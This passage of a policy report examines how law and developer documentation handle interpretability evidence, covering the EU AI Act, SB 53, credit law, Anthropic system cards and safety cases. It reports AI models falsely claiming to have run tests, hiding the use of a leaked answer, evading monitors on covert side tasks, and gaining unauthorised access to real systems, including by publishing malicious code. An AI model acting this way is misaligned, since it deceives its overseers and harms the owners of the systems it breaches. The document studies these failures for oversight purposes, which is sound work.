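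That is probably the closest the EU rules come to mentioning the kind of guarantee that compact proofs aim for. The Code does not require such guarantees, and no provider could currently supply one for the general behaviour of a large language model. Providers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but according to the 2026 regulation, codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity.

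Authorities can ask for more than the standard documents. The AI Office can order companies to provide access and "explanations" for AI systems under its supervision, including many built by the same company as the underlying model. It can also appoint independent experts and auditors. The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them, including to source code. An investigator could use these powers to demand a mechanistic analysis that a company had already done. But the powers do not amount to a general duty to understand the network, because a company cannot provide an explanation that no one has.

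### State laws, federal guidance and the White House accord

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and places stricter duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping with biological weapons or evading human control. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

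SB 53 requires a developer to notify the state, ordinarily within 15 days of discovery, if a model uses deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it is exempt. A coding agent's false claim that its tests had passed would rarely meet these conditions. The duty begins only when the developer discovers an incident, so it does not require the developer to search the model's activations for undetected deception.

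New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it close to the Californian law. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. Both laws therefore require companies to explain how they assess and manage risk. A company could include mechanistic evidence in its explanation, but it could instead rely on behavioural tests and security measures.

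The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, comes closer to recommending internal evidence. Its 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework* distinguishes explainability (how a system works) from interpretability (what its outputs mean to its users). NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI suggests documenting the results of explanation methods such as analysis of embeddings (the vectors that represent inputs), gradient-based attribution and counterfactual prompts. The first two need access to a model's internals, but the guidance is voluntary and a company could use counterfactual prompts alone.

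AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) lists interpretability among the federal government's research priorities. That may bring more money into the field, but it does not require providers to document anything.

The newest federal commitments come from the accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed at the White House in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports those that the companies have since accepted:

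- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

Interpretability does not appear in any of these commitments, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract before the auditor had examined anything. The value of the audits will depend partly on how much access auditors get to the models, since an auditor who can only converse with a model cannot use a probe or a feature dictionary.

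At the accord's launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). But the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

### Reasons for refusing credit

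American credit law is a mature example of a duty to explain, as lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses, the applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons. These must describe factors the lender actually considered, and saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. According to the official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

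The commentary describes how to find the reasons when a lender uses a scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose an applicant received 40 points for existing debts, where those people averaged 75, and 60 for income, where they averaged 70. The shortfalls are 35 and 10, so debt is the main reason.

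This method works because the score is a simple sum, and the points for debt don't depend on the applicant's income. A language model that reads the whole application has no table of points. The effect of a debt may depend on the applicant's job, the wording of a letter or the random choice of a token. A lender can avoid much of this difficulty by having the language model extract facts that an employee can check against the documents, and leaving the decision to a scorecard.

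The law requires a lender to name the factor that counted against an applicant, but not to explain how or why it did. Under the commentary, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. A lender can therefore comply without describing a mechanism, as long as it identifies the right factor.

### Explaining a decision and explaining a mechanism

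Tracing a model's output to parts of the network explains its mechanism, but explaining a decision requires connecting the result to facts about the case. If a language model recommends refusing a loan, the applicant may want to know whether an old unpaid bill made the difference. A circuit might show that attention heads in later layers influence the word "refuse" without showing what information about the applicant those heads carried.

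The lender can test the bill's effect more directly by removing it from the application and running the model again. Because outputs vary, it should run both versions many times. If the model recommends refusal in 90 of 100 runs with the bill and 20 of 100 without it, the bill clearly matters. This test requires no access to activations, but it can miss reasons that work together, such as two small debts that lead to refusal only in combination.

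Asking the model for its reasons is easier but much less reliable. Karvonen and colleagues found that a large open-weight model never identified a user's opinion as an influence when that opinion had changed its answer. A lender that copied a model's stated reasons into a refusal letter might therefore name factors that played no part. Mechanistic evidence could suggest which inputs to change, and an attribution graph with readable features would be more useful for this than a list of components. But the lender would still need the repeated runs to confirm the result.

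To account for this difference, Mahale generates two kinds of statement from each circuit. The statement for a human overseer, based on Annex IV and Article 14, begins with the part of the network that produced the behaviour. The statement for an affected person, based on Article 86, begins with the part of the input that mattered, which is much closer to what that person needs. Both kinds varied too much between analyses to meet Mahale's standard, and the main version for overseers differed in nearly three quarters of pairs.

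The mismatch is smaller for documents about the system as a whole. An authority that reads about a model's "general logic" may want to know whether the model uses postcodes as a proxy for ethnic origin. Finding a feature or circuit that suggests this could give the provider a reason to test for it, but the test would usually be the most useful evidence because it shows how changing the postcode affects decisions.

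### Liability for a false statement

Incorrect mechanistic evidence can also lead to a fine. Under the AI Act, a company that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 2026 regulation applies the same fines to requests from the AI Office. For providers of general-purpose models, the limit is €15 million or 3% of turnover, and the Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

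SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. New York's penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In credit cases, an individual can claim actual damages and up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

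Suppose the AI Office asks a supplier about its coding agent, and the supplier replies that "this model does not knowingly give false reports about its own work". A single lie could make that statement false. The supplier would be safer saying that it compared 10,000 reports with the logs, found no false ones, and estimated how many its checker might have missed. If it described those tests accurately, that statement would remain true even if the agent lied later.

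These rules give companies a reason to leave mechanistic evidence out of their documents. A provider may meet its duty by describing its architecture and test results, and describing a circuit as well would add a claim that could be wrong. But if an authority asks for all evidence of deception and the provider withholds an unfavourable probe result, its answer may be incomplete.

### The case for general wording

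The general wording is easy to defend because the AI Act covers simple scoring formulas as well as large language models, and a rule written around circuits would make little sense for many of these systems. Legislators also used phrases such as "where applicable" and "an appropriate type and degree of transparency", which let the duty vary with the system and the risk. The 2026 regulation continued this approach by removing the Commission's power to impose a template for monitoring plans, partly to give providers more flexibility.

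Requiring circuit diagrams would also give official status to unreliable evidence. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue that the field still lacks an agreed way to audit its experiments. They propose that researchers develop guidelines together, such as repeating an analysis on random data slices and reporting the cases where it fails. But they warn that passing a checklist can create "a false sense of rigor", and say nobody should trust an audit system until it has been tested and refined in practice.

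Documentation can be valuable without guaranteeing anything. Annex IV requires test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. After an accident, investigators can use these reports to establish what the company tested and what it knew, even if the tests provided little information about the input that caused the harm.

Under the general wording, a provider could describe a model's "general logic" in a paragraph that would fit almost any transformer and give an authority very little information. Requiring mechanistic evidence now would not solve this, because a detailed diagram can be just as uninformative about how a system will behave. It would be better to require providers who cite internal evidence to name the model version, the inputs, the method and its measured error rate. Standards bodies could include this in the standards they are still preparing, and the Commission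 can amend Annex IV as technology progresses, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

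## Interpretability evidence in system cards, risk reports and safety cases

The law does not require developers to look inside their models, but Anthropic does so and publishes some of the results in its system cards. A system card is the report a developer issues with a new model, covering its capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic uses analyses of model internals to find suspicious behaviour and to check whether its other tests are reliable, but its overall risk ratings depend much more on other evidence. The rating got worse in August 2026 because of real security incidents that Anthropic had not predicted from its audits.

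### Internal analyses in Anthropic's cards

The interpretability tools used on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic presented in April 2026, included a sparse autoencoder. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an outside summary of the system card, researchers trained it on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to estimate which features affected the output. The features had labels such as "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4a* of the same summary reports that the tools regularly found signs of rule-breaking and concealment while the model did something forbidden, even when its written reasoning contained no hint of this.

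The card for Claude Opus 4.7 describes a similar procedure that used preset concepts such as deception. Researchers sampled transcripts from training, kept those in which a relevant feature was unusually active, and reviewed them in groups. This is a good way to find transcripts worth reading, but like any search of a feature dictionary, it gives no error rate.

By July, Anthropic was using natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in sentences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains the procedure, which the company had also used for Claude Opus 5. An AI investigator based on Claude reads a transcript together with an NLA's descriptions of the model's activations. It looks for places where the descriptions differ from or go beyond what the model wrote. Claude then sorts the findings into patterns of behaviour, and people review them.

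The card lists ten patterns. In one, the model thinks a caveat matters but leaves it out of its answer. In another, it argues at length about whether to take a harmful action, although the descriptions suggest it had already decided. Some entries are hedged like the second, but most describe what "the model thinks" without hedging, even though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a substantial share of the NLA claims they could check were false.

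### A test run that never happened

One of the card's examples is a false test report, much like those that customers of coding agents worry about. In a chat with no tools for running code, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and produced two candidate strategies. It wrote in its testing notes that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had run nothing. The NLA's descriptions at those words included the statement that the model "never actually ran it in the session".

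The transcript alone proves that the statement was false, because the model had no way to run the game. The NLA adds evidence that the model knew this. That evidence would be stronger if the investigators had also examined sessions in which a model really had run such a test. The NLA might have learned that test results in a chat without tools are usually invented. If its descriptions also mentioned invention in those sessions, they would be only weak evidence that the model knew its statement here was false.

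The example also doesn't show how often such things happen. The investigator mostly read transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and all the activations came from the early version, not the released one. Anthropic concludes that the ten patterns resemble those in earlier models and that none indicates a significant misalignment concern. This conclusion rests on the judgement of people who have seen many such transcripts, and the card gives no threshold at which they would have decided otherwise.

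For the released model, behavioural tests are more informative. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But when the solution to a coding task had been left in the files by mistake, in 70.1% of cases it used the leaked answer without telling the user. Failing to mention the leaked answer is not a false statement, so a supplier could report this result and still maintain that the model "does not knowingly give false reports about its own work".

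### From examples to percentages

Anthropic also published figures on evaluation awareness for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that readings of the model's internals connect the awareness to a concrete choice. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

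cheema objects that the card says little or nothing about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The omission matters because the same percentage can be harmless or serious. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the scenarios it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 43% of all scenarios, the audit will find misbehaviour in 0.57% of them, which is a tolerable underestimate. But the most dangerous scenarios may also look the most artificial. If the model recognises 95% of those, the audit will find misbehaviour in only 0.05% of them, a twentieth of the true rate.

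Anthropic's researchers could measure the effect by making the model's activations look less like those of a model being tested during an audit, then counting how often it misbehaves. They already made this change to activations in their study of Opus 4.6. The measurement would make the 43% figure useful to readers.

### What changed the risk rating

In June, Anthropic (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "very low" in its card for Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same network with different safeguards. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compared the new model with Fable 5, arguing that it was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning properties. By September, the rating had risen to "low" in the Mythos 5.1 card. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how its models had behaved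 in cybersecurity evaluations.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that the rating still applied to Mythos 5.2, but called the company's risk assessment of each new model "a function of vibes", saying that the company gathers a lot of data and then makes up its mind.

In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic describes how four of its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 published malicious code in the main public repository of Python packages. A security company's scanner installed the code and leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the company's database.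 Throughout, the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

In the assessment of what went wrong, the company's researchers also trusted interpretability tools less than Mythos 5's written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting written reasoning and answers. They used two tools, NLAs and a "template lens", which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. If both tools indicated the same concept, the researchers counted this as meaningful evidence that the model had represented it. But they warned that NLA output can contain fabrications, and concluded only that the tools "weakly suggested" a mismatch between some of the model's statements and its internal state.

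Behavioural experiments gave clearer results. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action without its context, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly recognised such evidence as real for only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also edited the transcript to include stronger hints that the internet was real and let the model continue from there. These hints had little effect on its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An outsider could run experiments like these without access to the model's activations.

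Anthropic also withdrew its July explanation that the models carried out the attacks because they believed their targets were part of the simulation. It now regrets making "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what Claude had said. An NLA description is also an indirect report of a belief, so the same caution should apply to the system card's unqualified statements about what "the model thinks".

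### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides the main claim into smaller claims until evidence bears directly on each one. Its writers also list rebuttals, which are reasons the argument might fail, and either answer them or concede that they can't.

For the coding agent, the main claim might be that customers can safely accept its work based on its reports. The argument could be that false reports are rare and that reviewers catch most of them before the software goes into use. Comparing 10,000 reports with the logs would support the first part, and a trial with reviewers would support the second. One rebuttal is that the agent may report honestly only when it suspects a test. More tests of the same kind cannot address this objection, but evidence from inside the model might.

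Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, resembles a safety case for catastrophic harm. On misalignment, it argues for eight claims:

| Claim | In plain terms |
|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to be good at undermining oversight in secret |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low |
| 3 | Unknown severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment in particular contexts is low |
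| 5 | Mitigation is likely to work against known and context-dependent misalignment |
| 6 | Mitigation is somewhat likely to work against unknown widespread misalignment |
| 7 | The analysis covers enough kinds of threat |
| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low |

None of these claims is about a model's internals, so interpretability can only support them indirectly. One of the four grounds for Claim 3 is the alignment assessment, the company's collection of audits, monitoring and tests. In the Mythos 5.1 card, which updates the August case, the NLA analysis appears in the section on whether that assessment is reliable. Written out in full, this part of the argument would be:

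1. An investigator with an NLA found no sign of significant misalignment in the transcripts it read.
2. The alignment assessment would therefore have revealed severe misalignment, even in a model that tried to hide it.
3. The assessment revealed none, so severe misalignment is unlikely.

Current evidence is not enough to justify the step from 1 to 2. The investigator mostly read transcripts that monitoring had flagged, and a model that hid its intentions well would not have been flagged. Nobody knows how often an NLA detects misalignment that arose on its own, and auditors with the best tool in *AuditBench* often missed even planted behaviours. The Mythos 5 incident is direct evidence that an assessment can miss serious misbehaviour. Anthropic acknowledges, among the limitations of its case, that models may be better at undermining oversight than it believes and that evaluation awareness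 may be more common.

The other grounds for Claim 3 are experience with earlier models, experiments that deliberately trained models to misbehave, and a review of how the company trained the current models. According to the report's headings, each of the four grounds makes severe misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and together they make it "very unlikely". This stronger conclusion is reasonable if the grounds fail for different reasons. Suppose each would wrongly reassure the company about a misaligned model 20% of the time. If the errors were independent, all four would do so in 0.16% of cases. If there were also a 10% chance that the model could hide its misalignment well enough to defeat all four, the figure would be about 10%. Much of the case therefore depends on Claim 1.

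Claim 1 at least concerns something researchers can measure. In one test in the Mythos 5.1 card, an agent had to complete a harmful side task without making a monitor suspicious, using prompts that the testers had optimised for stealth. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 16% to 17% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in about 25% when it could not. These are percentages of all attempts, including those in which the agent failed at the task, so they are not the monitor's miss rate. But they come from known cases of misbehaviour, which the NLA analysis in the same card lacks.

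### What outsiders can check

Readers have to take much of a system card on trust. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four of Anthropic's earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It finds that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because those results depend on internal testing software, proprietary methods, very large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public.

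OpenAI's and Google's cards have similar limits. Anthropic reported more than either on how its models compare with competitors' and on test material that had leaked into the training data, although it had stopped disclosing some details of such leaks. Simula also criticises the Mythos 5 card for presenting a bad result under a reassuring headline. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

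Internal evidence is even harder to check. Anyone who reads the browser-game transcript can see that the model ran no test, but to check the NLA's output about it, they would need the activations and the NLA itself.

Outside evaluators get more access than ordinary readers, but usually not that much. To assess Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, METR (2026), an independent evaluator, had ten business days with the model and its visible reasoning. It also had scores on 212 benchmarks, a completed questionnaire and an interview with an employee. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied on some information from Anthropic and on access through the API, the interface software uses to send prompts to a model. Both times, Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

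METR has also reviewed Anthropic's arguments about risk. In March, its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on an unredacted copy of the Opus 4.6 report and other materials, and found that the report mostly presented its evidence clearly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this second review, but did neither. Such reviewers can judge whether the conclusions follow from the evidence in the document, but they cannot repeat an internal analysis to check the result.

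METR's investigation of the security incidents has wider terms, which include transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and conversations with employees, who may share confidential information. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators should routinely have the same access as employees, because tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems that arise during development. Apollo has an interest in the outcome, since it has been taking steps to become such an evaluator. But the incidents support its argument because they happened during the developer's own evaluations.

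A company could also allow a fair test without handing over its weights. The auditor would prepare a mix of honest and dishonest transcripts and keep the labels secret. The company would run its NLA or probe on them and return the results, and the auditor would count the hits and false alarms. This would give readers an error rate calculated by the auditor rather than the company, but it would not show that the method works on misalignment nobody has seen before.

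More access will not help much if the claims are too vague to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that evidence could clearly confirm or refute. The August Risk Report is a partial exception, since its claims are numbered and can be criticised separately. But an auditor asked to verify that a risk is "somewhat likely to be mitigated" would still have to decide what would count as evidence against that claim.

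### The case for using internal evidence

The Mythos 5 incident is also one of the best arguments for looking inside a model, because evidence from activations does not depend on the model's account of itself. Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught the incident. New monitors that read the model's reasoning missed it, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor that relies on a model's own account can repeat the model's mistakes. Mythos 5.1 is also among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, according to its system card.

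That makes such evidence worth developing, but it is too early to rely on it. Even in hindsight, with the whole transcript, the interpretability tools gave only weak evidence of a mismatch, while monitors designed to block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. For now, internal evidence is most useful for deciding where to investigate and for challenging conclusions based on text alone.

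*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that behavioural tests alone cannot provide the guarantees regulators want, and proposes eight requirements for auditing a model's mechanisms. Under these requirements, experts in a field such as medicine define what the model must or must not do, and technical auditors find and validate the relevant circuits. Someone then translates the resulting explanation into terms the experts understand, with an estimate of how much of the behaviour it accounts for (its coverage). If the auditors correct a fault, they verify that the correction lasts and has no harmful side effects.

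According to the paper, current methods fail two of the eight requirements: finding circuits automatically in large models, and translating those circuits faithfully into the experts' concepts with measured coverage. The second failure is more serious for a claim that something is absent from a model. NLAs avoid part of the first problem because they describe activations without finding a circuit. But their descriptions leave things out at an unknown rate, so an auditor still cannot say how much of the model's computation they cover.

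Auditors can already meet the requirement to verify corrections. Basu and colleagues verified theirs and found that most of the missed medical hazards remained uncorrected. An auditor who reported this result would have met the requirement and told the customer not to rely on the correction.

### Rewriting an overstated claim

Suppose the supplier of a coding agent has drafted the sentence "internal analysis confirms the model is not deceptive". The sentence doesn't specify the model version, method or inputs, and it presents a failure to find deception as proof that there is none. The entry below, which uses invented numbers, could replace it.

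| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | The supplier found no knowingly false statement about test results in the reports it examined |
| Model version | Release 2.1, with the system prompt and tools in use on 1 October |
| Method | A linear probe on one layer, with a threshold fixed before the test; reviewers compared every flagged report with the logs |
| Inputs covered | 20,000 reports drawn at random from October's Python tasks |
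| Detection rate on known cases | The probe flagged 70 of 100 knowingly false reports (95% confidence interval 60% to 79%); most of those it missed involved very long logs |
| False alarms | It flagged 12 of 4,000 reports known to be true, and 61 of the 20,000, all of which turned out to be true |
| Analyst choices | Twelve versions of the probe, with different layers, tokens and seeds, caught 48% to 74% of the known cases; none led to a false report among the 20,000 |
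| Independent checks | An outside auditor supplied 50 false and 50 true reports without labels; the probe flagged 33 of the false ones and none of the true ones |
| Conditions for withdrawal | Any change to the weights, system prompt or tools; a detection rate below 60% on new known cases; more than 3 confirmed knowingly false reports per 10,000 |

The last limit follows from the other figures. With no hits in 20,000 reports, the share of reports that are false and that the probe would catch is below 0.0184%, with 97.5% confidence. The probe catches at least 60% of false reports, also with 97.5% confidence. Dividing 0.0184% by 0.6 gives an upper limit of about 3 false reports in 10,000. Each of the two bounds has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the result holds with at least 95% confidence. The limit depends heavily on whether the known cases resemble the lies the agent would tell.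 If the probe caught only 10% of those lies, the limit would be about 18 in 10,000.

The supplier should therefore explain the known cases as fully as the probe, including how it obtained the 100 false reports and why it believes the agent knew they were false. One reason might be that the agent gave the true result once testers removed the pressure to claim success. If all 100 came from prompts that told the agent to lie, readers could infer little from the 70% about lies it tells unprompted.

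The row on analyst choices applies Mahale's test of whether competent analysts would file the same statement. Here all twelve did, although their detection rates varied widely. The note on long logs follows Lan and colleagues' advice to report the cases where a method fails. Customers with long logs can also see from the note that they should rely less on the result.

The entry includes no claim about what causes false reports, so it needs no ablation. To add that a particular feature causes them, the supplier would also have to run the on-and-off checks that Barez and colleagues recommend.

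Filling in such an entry takes far more work than writing the original sentence, and a supplier may be unable to complete the row on known cases. If so, it should describe the analysis as a search for leads and draw no conclusion about honesty. A supplier that can complete every row could tell its customers: "We checked 20,000 reports by release 2.1 with a probe that catches about 70% of known false reports, and found none that was knowingly false."
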